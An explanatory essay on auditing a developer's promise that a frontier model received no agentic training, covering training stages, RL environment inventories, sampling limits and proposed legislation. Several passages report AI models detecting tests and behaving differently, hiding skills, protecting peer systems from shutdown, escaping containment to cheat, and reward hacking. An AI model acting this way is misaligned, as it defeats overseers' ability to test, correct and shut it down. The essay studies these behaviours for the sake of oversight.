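# Verifying that a frontier AI model was not trained for autonomous agency

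## What the commitment is and how models learn to act

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and developers increasingly train them to work as agents. An agent works towards a goal over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Some researchers think the gravest risks of advanced AI come from combining high intelligence with the pursuit of goals. They want models that are very good at reasoning and science without being trained to act on their own. A developer who agreed could promise to leave that training out, and a regulator would then need a way to check that the developer had kept the promise.

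A hypothetical company sells chemists a model that answers hard questions about reaction mechanisms, and says it trained the model to reason but never to act. The regulator applies lighter rules to such models, so it has to decide whether to believe the company. Talking to the model will not help much, because a model with long practice at operating a computer may answer a chemistry question the same way as a model with none.

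The commitment is the company's promise that a given model received no agentic training. Agentic training means any training on multi-step interaction with tools or an environment, whether the model imitates examples or earns a reward. Because the commitment covers a model's training rather than its abilities, a developer could keep it and still produce a passable agent, or break it and produce a clumsy one. Checking the commitment requires a more precise rule than this definition.

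### Where acting can enter training

Rob Wiblin described language model training as two stages when introducing a 2026 interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on the podcast 80,000 Hours. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and reinforcement learning then moves it towards responses that people say they like. An auditor needs to divide training into four stages, because a model can gain agentic skill in any of them.

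Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer repeatedly adjusts the model to predict each next token in a vast body of documents. The developer may not intend to teach agency at this stage, but the documents can contain examples of it. For instance, a terminal session pasted by a programmer shows each command followed by the computer's output, so it records someone acting and responding to the results. The web now also contains transcripts produced by AI agents.

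Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining in which the developer switches to selected data, often heavy in mathematics and code. The model is still trained to predict tokens, but the data can include thousands of trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, its actions and the results it received. A company could therefore truthfully deny any agentic fine-tuning even if it had taught its model a good deal about acting during mid-training.

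In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples. A chat assistant learns from questions with good answers, and an agent learns from whole trajectories produced by people or an older model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes last, though some developers alternate between fine-tuning and RL over several rounds. In RL, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. It practises in an environment, which comprises the task, the tools, the simulated surroundings and the scoring program. The model can find methods that no earlier example contained, so one would expect RL to produce the most agentic skill. Developers save checkpoints during training, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. An outsider with access to these could test roughly when a skill appeared.

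### One answer against forty steps

Using RL does not by itself breach the commitment, because developers also use it to teach reasoning. For example, a model may receive a mathematics problem, write out its reasoning and give a number. A program then compares the number with the known answer and awards 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. The model receives no new input while it works, and the training record holds a question, a response and a score.

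Now suppose the task is to fix a bug that makes software print the wrong date on reports. The model has a command line and a copy of the code. It lists the files, opens one, runs the tests and reads an error message. At step 15 it edits a function. At step 16 the tests show that the edit has broken something else, so the model undoes it and looks elsewhere. At step 40 it declares the job finished. The scoring program then runs more tests, which the model has not seen, and gives a score of 1 if they all pass. This record contains forty actions and nearly as many replies from the computer, but still only one score.

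In the simplest version of the method, the developer changes the model's weights in proportion to

(R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ), summed over the steps t = 1 to T.

R is the score and b is the average score over several attempts at the same task. At step t, aₜ is what the model wrote, hₜ is everything that came before it, and π is the probability the model assigned to writing it. ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that text more likely. If an attempt scores above the average, training makes everything the model did in it more likely, and if it scores below, less likely. T, the number of steps, is 1 for the mathematics problem and 40 for the software task. In the software task, the single score at the end affects the probability of every earlier choice, such as undoing a bad edit at step 16, as well as the choice to stop at step 40. The developer is therefore rewarding actions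 for what they lead to in an environment that responds to them.

The formula is the same in both cases, so an auditor who knows only which RL algorithm a developer used learns almost nothing about whether the model was trained for agency. The evidence has to come from the environments and the trajectories. The boundary is also less clear than it looks from the two examples. A long piece of mathematical reasoning also contains false starts and corrections, which the final score rewards, and some of this habit of trying and correcting may carry over to acting.

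### The case for withholding agency

An outright ban has had prominent advocates since April 2024, when *Science* published *Regulating advanced artificial agents* by Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell (2024). The paper is about what they call long-term planning agents, which are systems that plan far ahead in pursuit of a goal. They argue that such a system has an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, and that this incentive comes with long-term planning in general, not only with RL. They therefore propose that developers not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments place stringent controls on the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting, so that a regulator learns of such a system while it is still in production.

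The authors say that developers should not simply build the agent and then test it, because tests of a sufficiently capable planning agent are unlikely to uncover the dangerous tendency. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), which cites their article, describes two ways an agent might pass. It might recognise a test and behave harmlessly during it, much as people do in job interviews. More simply, it might behave harmlessly until a fixed date by which it could expect to be in use. Bengio went further on 80,000 Hours, saying that the most advanced systems already detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

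This makes it hard to check the commitment by testing. Testers use prompts, software or a little further training to bring out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. If the chemists' model does badly on an agent test after thorough elicitation, the regulator can safely conclude that it lacks the skill only if the model has no motive to hide it. But a developer who secretly trained an agent may also have given it that motive, so the test is least reliable when the developer has broken the commitment. The training transcript is the complete record of a run, with its data, code, settings and checkpoints in order. Relying on it requires the developer's honesty rather than the model's cooperation, which is perhaps an easier problem to solve.

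Cohen and colleagues would ban a class of systems above some level of capability, whoever builds them. The commitment, by contrast, is one developer's statement about one model of any capability, and it rules out only a certain kind of training.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that developers might build instead, which explains the world and estimates probabilities but does not pursue goals. They divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (its preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (its knowledge and its ability to reason with it). They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear, so removing one would avert most ways of losing control. Their design reduces affordances and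 aims to eliminate goal-directedness while keeping intelligence.

Bengio and his co-authors count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that has learned only to match the frequencies in its data has no preference, but it gains one if the developer makes it count one class double. In their view, a language model that has only been pretrained is not goal-directed either, and it usually becomes so later, through instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions and good replies) and RL from human feedback. Both can be done with single-turn conversations, so a developer could keep the commitment to the letter and still produce a model that Bengio and his co-authors would call goal-directed.

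Bengio later argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that part of the problem starts even earlier, because pretraining on human writing passes on human drives, including self-preservation. His example was "peer-preservation", in which AI systems went against instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this easier to explain as imitation of people than as a by-product of reward, since it is not clear what the system gains. This argument by elimination is not conclusive, but if he is right, leaving out agentic training removes only one source of unwanted goals.

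Bengio and colleagues concede that even an untuned language model can serve as an agent inside a suitable scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold prompts the model for what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, feeds back the result and repeats. They list the same method among the ways a user might turn a Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. A commitment about training cannot rule this out. It may increase the further training that somebody would need to turn the model into a competent agent, but by how much is an empirical question.

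Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI, and in July 2026 LawZero released a formal safety argument for its central component, a predictor. The predictor takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets two main conditions on the predictor's training. The developer must first rewrite most of the training text so that "X" becomes "someone claimed X", which gives the model human claims to explain rather than to imitate. The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it may never reward the predictor for what its answers cause in the world. The developer may not even choose between two checkpoints by how well their predictions turned out after release. Ordinary code that people can inspect carries out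 any actions the system has to take, such as using a tool, behind a guardrail that withholds any output whose predicted harm is too high.

Their main theorem bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If all possible predictors are sorted into bands by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training has favoured one predictor over another. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If, for illustration, one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could raise that share at most a hundredfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in ten thousand. The algebra is simple, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that R and C are both small. The authors argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated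 false answers, which few predictors would give. They argue that C is small because training without rewards for consequences would not specifically favour those predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a measurement, and the authors list requirements for rewriting the data without giving an algorithm that meets them.

Little of this seems to carry over to the chemists' model. A developer who follows the usual recipe but skips the agentic training has still trained on raw human text, and has probably rewarded answers for pleasing people. Such a model meets neither condition. The theorem supports a much stricter promise than the commitment, so defending the commitment on safety grounds requires a different argument, for instance that a model with less practice at long tasks is less able to carry out a harmful plan. Bengio and colleagues also state that their guarantee covers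 goals arising inside the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that others build on top of the predictor.

### The demand for agents

Wiblin writes that, until recently, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that the world wants agents and Scientist AI is not one. Customers pay to have work done, and Bengio acknowledges this demand. The abstract of his talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* lists the commercial value of automating human tasks among the causes of the rise in agentic capability. Safety researchers also use agents to write code and run experiments, and without agents they would have to keep pace with companies that had them.

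Bengio and his colleagues reply that a guardrail needs no agency, because stopping a harmful action takes only a prediction that the action would do harm. They also argue that science may need less agency than people suppose, since a system that estimates probabilities well can help choose which experiment to run. Bengio asks companies not to let an AI system they cannot trust design the next generation, because it might plant backdoors in the code it writes. That is a good reason to keep agents from building their own successors, but a much weaker reason to keep a researcher from using one to tidy a dataset.

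Bengio's newest reply makes a partial concession. LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI, which would choose actions by using the honest predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. This is roughly the loop that the 2025 paper listed as a hazard. Bengio argues that the agent can keep the predictor's guarantees, partly because the predictor also estimates how reliable its own answers are and can reject a question when that estimate is low. He may be right, but the best-known programme for non-agentic AI now treats the non-agent as a stage on the way to a safer agent. Critics doubt both that the approach is technically sound and that it will arrive in time. Wiblin puts LawZero's philanthropic funding at about $35 million, whereas a model at frontier scale would need billions.

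The Logic reported in February 2026 that the Canadian government had also signed a letter of intent to back LawZero (*Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA. LawZero then had roughly 40 staff, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate aim was a tool that other companies could attach to their existing models, and it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

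The leading companies, by contrast, train their models to act and to pursue objectives, as Jonathan Barry put it in November 2026 in Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Two months earlier, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio described recent examples of the trouble this can bring, in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. A company that made the commitment would give up revenue that its rivals collect. It could recover some of that revenue by secretly adding agentic training, so the regulator in the chemists' case has good reason to want more than the company's word.

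## Turning the promise into rules an auditor can check

AI companies have previously made promises that outsiders could not check. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists three. Meta promised to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if the technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if the technology advanced faster than the company's safeguards. Sanders's office complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. An auditor would struggle to judge whether that complaint is fair, because each promise depends on the company's own opinion of what is safe.

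The chemists' company has made a more definite promise, that it trained its model to reason but never to act. This could still refer to what the company put into the model, what the finished model can do, or what the company intended. An auditor would need different evidence for each.

### Inputs, results and purposes

The commitment is an input rule, which means it covers what goes into the model. A complete training transcript with nothing agentic in it would show that the company kept the commitment, and a single simulated office environment in the reinforcement learning logs would show that it didn't. A company could break the rule by accident if it bought a set of worked mathematics solutions and didn't notice that a tenth of them were trajectories of a model using a command line. A dishonest company could pass the audit by leaving a training run out of the transcript, or by starting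 from weights that somebody else had already trained to act autonomously.

It could also leave the agentic data in the transcript and disguise it. When a model imitates a trajectory, the developer adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ), summed over the steps t = 1 to T,

where aₜ is again what the model should write at step t and hₜ is everything before it. Each term involves a single step. A developer can therefore cut a forty-step trajectory into forty examples, each with the history as the question and the next action as the answer. The sum is the same, and so, near enough, is what the model learns, but the files now look like a collection of single-turn questions. An input rule has to classify data by how somebody produced it, whatever format the developer stores it in.

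A results rule limits what the finished model can do. The company might promise that its model completes fewer than 5% of a fixed set of office tasks. A sound test result above 5% refutes the promise, whatever the transcript contains. A result below 5% is weaker evidence, since it may only reflect poor elicitation. An honest company could break the rule because training in reasoning alone raised the model's score above the limit, or because somebody wrote a better scaffold six months after release. The rule could also be evaded by training an agent and then training it to do badly on tests. A company can decide to obey an input rule, but it may not know whether it has obeyed a results rule until it has paid for the training.

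A purpose rule forbids training aimed at agency. An auditor would examine plans, budgets, staff messages and the measurements engineers used to choose between checkpoints. Records that show a different aim for each training task would support the promise. If the engineers always kept the checkpoint with the best score on an agent test, they were aiming at agency, even if every training example was plain mathematics. But an honest company could look guilty because a manager once wrote that the model would make a great agent, or because its safety team ran agent tests on every checkpoint. The audit could also miss a violation if the company was careful about what it wrote down. For example, the company could label an environment for fixing software "code reasoning" and train on it exactly as before.

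The input rule seems the best basis for the commitment, because the developer controls the inputs and should have a record of them before any dispute arises. Testing is still worthwhile, because if the model performs far better as an agent than its declared training would suggest, the auditor has a reason to go back to the records. Evidence of purpose is most useful for tasks that are hard to classify.

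### A results rule before Congress

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that shows what a results rule involves. It has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on any system that equals or outperforms people at a wide variety of mental work, and on any that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. This definition does not concern training, so the chemists' company could produce a flawless transcript and still break the law if its model matched people at enough kinds of mental work.

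The words about modification extend the ban from what a model does now to what somebody could make it do. This is reasonable, since a non-agentic model offers little protection if a customer can turn it into an agent over a weekend. But an auditor cannot apply "easily" without a stated limit on hours, money or data. For agency, the relevant quantity is the amount of further training needed to turn the model into a competent agent, which testers can try to measure. Other bills have similar gaps. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 Senate bill under which a federal programme would assess systems able to operate autonomously for long periods, but a tester would need to know whether a long period means an hour or a month.

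The sponsors' summary covers systems that match human performance as well as those that exceed it. When the bill was introduced, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) described one that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A model exactly as good as a person would be illegal under the summary's wording but legal under either report's. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test that ability directly, so an auditor would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

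The bill does list lesser abilities, and they have drawn the sharpest criticism. Del Schlangen reported in Reason in November 2026 that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Schlangen objects that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to automate research on smarter AI and to hack into computers, which is another of the six traits. By the sponsors' account, then, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already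 have. Schlangen concedes that the meaning of "greatly accelerate" is open to argument, but doesn't think the same is true of "automate".

The bill's ban on precursor traits is separate from its pause, and it might well reach the chemists' model too. A model that is very good at chemistry could help somebody design a chemical weapon, and the company could not defend itself by showing that it had left out agentic training. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call, but this does not answer the objection, because the ban could still apply to systems that are not paused.

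The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had opposed the bill the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supported a federal AI agency and was open to a temporary pause, but he thought a permanent, unilateral ban went too far. He was responding to an outline, since the sponsors had not yet released the full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

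The same bill also contains an input rule, under which, Stan reports, the pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. A company can calculate before a run whether it will reach that threshold, and an auditor can check the calculation against computing records. But an auditor cannot tell from the number of operations whether the model practised acting. Roll Call reports that the bill would also make companies submit plans to a new federal department before development. An auditor could use these plans as evidence of purpose.

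In November, Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Schlangen notes that the term appears only once in that bill and is not defined. Congress used to leave many such gaps to federal agencies. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) argues that this became much harder after the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which weakened the agencies' authority to interpret statutes. If Congress wrote the commitment into law, it would probably have to define agentic training in the statute itself.

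### Which training tasks count as agentic

A useful definition would lead two auditors examining the same environment to the same answer. They can start by counting turns, the times in one attempt that the model sends something out and gets something back. They should check whether the model sees this feedback before it finishes, because a scoring program may run tools whose output the model never sees. They should also check whether the environment has lasting state, meaning that changes such as a deleted file persist. In RL, they should note whether a score follows each action or comes only at the end. Finally, they should record whether the model or a program decides what happens next, because a model learns less about directing its own work if a program decides.

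These features combine into a working rule. A task is agentic if, within one attempt, the model uses a tool or acts on an environment at least twice, sees the result of an earlier action before taking a later one, and either chooses its next step or receives one score for all the steps together. Applying the rule to six hard cases gives these results.

| Task | Turns | Feedback during the attempt | Lasting state | When the score comes | Who chooses the next step | Agentic? |
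|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator call inside reasoning | One or several | A number | None | After the final answer | The model | No for one call; yes for several, unless the rule exempts calculators |
| Code scored by unit tests in one turn | One | None | None | After the only answer | There is no next step | No |
| Fixed repair pipeline | Several | Test results | The edited code | After each stage, or only at the end | A program | No with a score for each stage; yes with one score for all |
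| Multi-step web search | Many | Search results and pages | Usually none | After the final answer | The model | Yes |
| Simulated office software | Many | Screens and messages | Files, calendars, sent mail | Usually at the end | The model | Yes |
| Text game | Many | Descriptions of the scene | Position, objects held | Usually at the end | The model | Yes |

The commitment covers any multi-step interaction with tools, so even repeated use of a calculator counts as agentic, which may seem harsh. A rule-writer who wants to allow calculators should exempt them explicitly rather than stretch the definition. The exemption could cover any tool whose output depends only on what the model has just sent. It would not cover a Python interpreter that keeps variables and files between calls, though many engineers would think of one as a calculator.

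The unit-test case depends on a setting. If the scoring program runs the tests after the model has finished, the model has only written an answer. If the program returns the error messages and lets the model try again, the model is acting, seeing the result and acting again. A developer may file both versions under the same name, so an auditor reviewing an inventory of environments needs the settings and some sample trajectories.

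In the repair pipeline, a program asks the model to find the faulty file, then write a fix, then write a test for the fix. If training scores each answer separately, the model practises three skills without learning how one answer affects the next. But when there is only a single score at the end, RL reinforces the choice of file when the later fix works, so the model learns from consequences even though it never sets the order of work.

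A science company will probably want an exemption for web search most of all, since chemists want answers that reflect recent papers. This exemption would be large, because to search well over many steps, a model has to decide what to look for, judge what it finds, change course and decide when to stop, and an agent needs much the same skills for other work. The company could get part of the benefit by having a program fetch the papers before the model starts.

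Text games are easy to overlook because they look like toys. The model types "open the drawer", the game describes what is inside, and the model decides what to do with it. This task has the same features as office work, while a request for the best move in a printed chess position has none of them.

The rules need a separate provision for conversation, because a strict auditor could otherwise fail almost every chat model. Training a model to imitate ordinary conversations without tools need not count as training for autonomous agency. RL with a simulated customer should count if the score depends on what the customer does after several exchanges, because the customer is then an environment that the model learns to influence.

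### Why a negative needs a complete record

A company that wants to prove that it trained on a certain textbook can point to the part of the run that used it. Proving that it trained on nothing agentic is much harder. The final weights are the sum of everything the company did to the model:

W_T = W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW_T.

W₀ is the set of starting weights, each ΔW is the change from one update, and T is now the number of updates. A claim that training included nothing of a certain kind concerns all of these terms, including W₀, while a claim that it included something concerns only one or a few. If the transcript leaves out a stretch of updates, the model could have learned to act autonomously during that stretch.

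*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) works through this problem for a public data trust that wants to confirm that a developer trained only on the trust's data. The developer supplies a chain of checkpoints and identifies the data used to train each one into the next. The trust verifies these links and must also check that the developer had not already trained the first checkpoint, W₀, on private data. Verifying every link means repeating the training, and developers may not want to hand over the checkpoints and data.

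*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a record that a trainer can add to but not alter. A verifier could use it to check whether the trainer used a given sample or left it out. Checking that a sample was left out requires the training data as well as the model. With the final weights alone, the method does not protect against a trainer who falsely claims to have left a sample out. Even with the training data, the method only checks particular samples, while the commitment excludes a whole category, so somebody still has to read the records and decide which ones belong to that category.

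*ExclaveFL* (2024) concludes that an outsider who can only send questions to a model cannot verify claims about its training, so people generally accept those claims on the developer's reputation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. The commitment needs a procedure of this kind that covers the whole training run.

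### None at all, or less than a stated share

If the rule allows no agentic items at all, the auditor has to search everything, stopping early only if one turns up, because a single item breaks the rule. If the rule allows agentic items below a stated share, the auditor can estimate the share from a random sample, provided that the sample is drawn from a complete list and the developer does not choose it.

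Sampling cannot establish zero. If a share p of the documents is agentic, a random sample of n documents misses all of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of the documents are agentic, an auditor who reads 3,000 chosen at random has about a 5% chance of finding none. An auditor who finds none can therefore be about 95% confident that the share is below 0.1%, assuming that the auditor recognises agentic documents on sight. A collection of ten billion documents could still contain nearly ten million agentic ones.

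A percentage limit on trajectories must specify the total it is measured against, which should be the tokens in each training stage rather than in the whole run. Suppose a company adds 10 billion tokens of trajectories during mid-training. They make up 0.1% of a training run of 10 trillion tokens, but 10% of a mid-training stage of 100 billion. The company could meet a 1% limit on the whole run while still training its model intensively to act during that stage. Counting tasks instead of tokens can also mislead, because one attempt at an office task may produce far more text than one attempt at a mathematics problem.

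A sensible rule would set a limit of zero for RL environments, fine-tuning sets and any trajectories that the developer collected or generated on purpose, and allow a small stated share of stray agent transcripts in web text. The developer chose the items in the first group and can list them, but nobody can promise that trillions of tokens of web text contain no agent transcripts. Strictly, this tolerance departs from the commitment, so the developer should include it in the promise from the start rather than raise it after an auditor finds something.

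### False alarms and missed violations

A false alarm occurs when the auditor reports a breach by a developer who kept the rule. The developer suffers most of the harm, through delay, lost sales and a damaged reputation, and its customers may lose a useful model. If false alarms are common, other companies have less reason to make the commitment. The auditor can also miss a violation and clear a developer who broke the rule. The public is then exposed to the risk of an agent governed by rules meant for a less risky system, and honest competitors lose business to a rival that did not keep to the same limits.

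Even a fairly accurate audit can produce many false alarms if few companies cheat. Suppose auditors examine 100 models, of which 5 break the rule. If the audit catches 80% of violations and wrongly accuses 4% of honest developers, it will produce 4 correct findings and about 4 false ones, so about half of the accused companies would be innocent.

Auditors need to know a test's false-alarm rate to make this calculation, and for some tests they cannot find it out. Membership inference is a method of guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that it cannot serve as proof. Measuring how often the method wrongly flags a model would require models trained without the text, and nobody can efficiently retrain a frontier model to get them. They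 accept some other evidence, such as a model's response to marked data that somebody planted in advance. A suspicious membership result could still justify a closer look at the records, but it should not be the basis of a finding.

If the rule is "none at all," an auditor who reports a single stray transcript is correct, because the developer did break the rule, however trivially. More careful auditing would only find more such cases, so the remedy is to change the rule.

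Penalties affect how cautious an auditor has to be. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties in the Sanders-Casar bill, which go up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A regulator with only that punishment available would need very strong evidence before acting, and would let many probable violations pass. If the company instead first lost its lighter rules until it could explain the finding, the regulator could act on weaker evidence.

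## Inspecting the inventory of reinforcement-learning environments

The chemists' company says it used reinforcement learning (RL) only to teach reasoning. To check this, an auditor needs an inventory of every environment in which the model practised, with enough detail to apply the working rule to each. RL is a good place to begin, partly because a developer uses far fewer environments than documents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used 147 environments to train a model with 120 billion parameters to work in teams of agents, so an auditor could open every one.

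### The parts of an environment

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how a team at Amazon turned an open pretrained model into an assistant and agent. One environment the team used imitates a music streaming service. In one task, the model must create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. It can call tools that read or change a database, including one that adds a playlist to the current user's account. The attempt ends when the model replies without calling a tool, when it uses up its allowance of calls or text, or when something crashes. A scoring program then returns 1 if the database meets the task's conditions and 0 if it doesn't.

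The environment therefore has a task set, tools, a state (here the database), a turn limit and a scoring program. An auditor needs the last four to apply the working rule. The wording of the tasks matters less, because a request for a playlist and a request to delete one use the same four components.

Developers do not agree on what counts as one environment, according to Epoch AI's FAQ on RL environments, for which Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry. Some people use the word for a single container and others for a collection of them. The number of tasks per environment also varies. A replica of Excel may support hundreds, whereas a coding environment often holds only one, because a copy of a code repository is easy to set up. A company that reports 40 environments may therefore mean 40 tasks or 40,000. An inventory for an audit should list each combination of tools,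 state, turn limit and scoring program as a separate entry.

### What each entry should record

For each entry the inventory should hold:

- its name, version, builder and the location of its code
- the number of tasks the developer acquired and the number left after filtering
- every tool the model could call, including any that the scaffold added
- what lasts from one call to the next, and what the model sees after each call
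- the limits on turns and text that applied during the run
- the scoring program and the moment at which it runs
- each use of the environment, whether for RL, for testing or for producing examples to imitate
- the updates it contributed to, the number of attempts it supplied, and its share of all attempts and of all tokens

The developer has to log the shares in the last item, because nobody can work them out from the sizes of the task sets. The 147 environments in Avalon-M1 contain about 2.2 million tasks, and science and education account for 85% of the tasks but only 15% of the environments. Zarov and colleagues chose an environment first and then a task within it, so the science collections did not dominate. They also favoured environments where the model's performance was changing fastest and added some environments partway through, so each environment's share changed during the run.

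Suppose the chemists' company hands over the following inventory, which covers 4 million attempts.

| Entry | Tools and state | Turn limit | When the score comes | Updates | Share of attempts | Agentic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction questions | None | 1 | After the answer | 3,000 | 60% | No |
| Contest programming | None for the model; the scorer runs the code | 1 | After the answer | 1,500 | 30% | No |
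| Quantities | Calculator without memory | 8 | After the final answer | 900 | 8% | Yes, unless the promise exempts calculators |
| Synthesis planner | Simulated yield after each of three stages | 3 | Once, at the end | 200 | 1.5% | Yes |
| Code reasoning B | Command line and files | 30 | Once, at the end | 70 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Laboratory office | Mail, calendar and files | 100 | Once, at the end | 0 | 0% | Yes, but listed for testing only |

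The first two entries are easy to clear. Whether the calculator entry can be cleared depends on how the promise is worded. The synthesis planner is agentic for the same reason that a fixed repair pipeline with one final score is.

"Code reasoning B" is the most serious entry, despite its name and small share. It supplied 20,000 attempts in which the model worked at a command line for up to 30 turns. If those attempts averaged 20 times the length of the others, they made up about 9% of the tokens. The laboratory office is also plainly agentic, but the company has not broken the commitment if it used that environment only to test the model, so the auditor has to confirm the zero in that row.

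### Obtaining the list

The auditor could not assemble an inventory of reinforcement-learning environments from what the leading companies publish. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which covers the models' training, abilities and risks, Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company checks environments before training for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task, and for instructions that do not match the scoring. It also ran a separate screen for environments that might reward a model for pursuing goals in the wider world or for gaining power. No environment scored highly, and staff found nothing concerning when they read the highest-scoring ones.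 Anthropic concedes that the main check missed some problem environments until after the company had trained on them, and that it has not measured how well the check works. It redacted some of the discussion to protect intellectual property but planned to show the redacted text to some outside reviewers.

This suggests that the list an auditor wants already exists in some form, since a company must be able to find its environments to screen them. Also checking each environment's turn limit and tool access during screening should be much easier than judging whether a task encourages power-seeking.

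Teams with less to protect publish more detail. Zarov and colleagues give the number of environments and tasks in each of eight sectors, but readers can't infer turn limits from a sector. Chang and colleagues give tasks, filters, rewards and batch sizes for most stages. For the stage that trained their model to work in a terminal, they give about 4,000 tasks and a batch size but not the number of updates, so readers can't calculate how many attempts the model made in that stage. An auditor should ask for settings exported directly from the training system, because a summary prepared for the audit could omit the same details, by accident or on purpose.

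### Comparing the list with other records

Purchase records are a useful first comparison because they come at least partly from outside the developer. The market for environments is large. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year. Their interviewees described contracts that often reach six or seven figures a quarter, prices of roughly $200 to $2,000 for a task, and about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a product like Slack. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports on a start-up that builds simulated jobs for agents. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, October 2026) profiles a supplier of simulated finance work whose chief executive says its customers include four of the top five closed-source American AI labs.

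In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market, and notes that vendors serve only a handful of well-known customers. An auditor could therefore write to a few vendors, ask what they delivered to the chemists' company, and look for each delivery in the inventory. The auditor may need to check vendors' names carefully, because vendors change hands. Shao reports that Mercor, a large data supplier, agreed to buy the environment builder Deeptune four months after Deeptune had raised $43 million.

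An invoice shows that a company had an environment but not how the company used it, and the vendor may not know either. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used the company's environments for RL and how much for generating examples. Dagher proposes requiring vendors to establish what a customer will train before selling to it. His purpose is to keep American training data from Chinese developers, but the same paperwork would help an auditor.

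The absence of an invoice shows even less. Developers build many environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and others are free. Chang and colleagues took the tasks for all three of their agentic RL stages from public collections, so an auditor who searched Amazon's purchases for environments might have found nothing. The service that ran the team's isolated test computers cost around $10,000 a month to maintain, which would hardly stand out in a frontier developer's accounts.

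Code repositories should reveal environments that the company built or downloaded. The auditor can search them for scoring programs, tool definitions and the files that assign environments to a run, then match each result to an entry in the inventory. The auditor needs the change history as well as the current code to establish which version of each environment was in use at each training update. During the Avalon-M1 run, the team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, so the final version of an environment could differ from the one used to train the model a week earlier.

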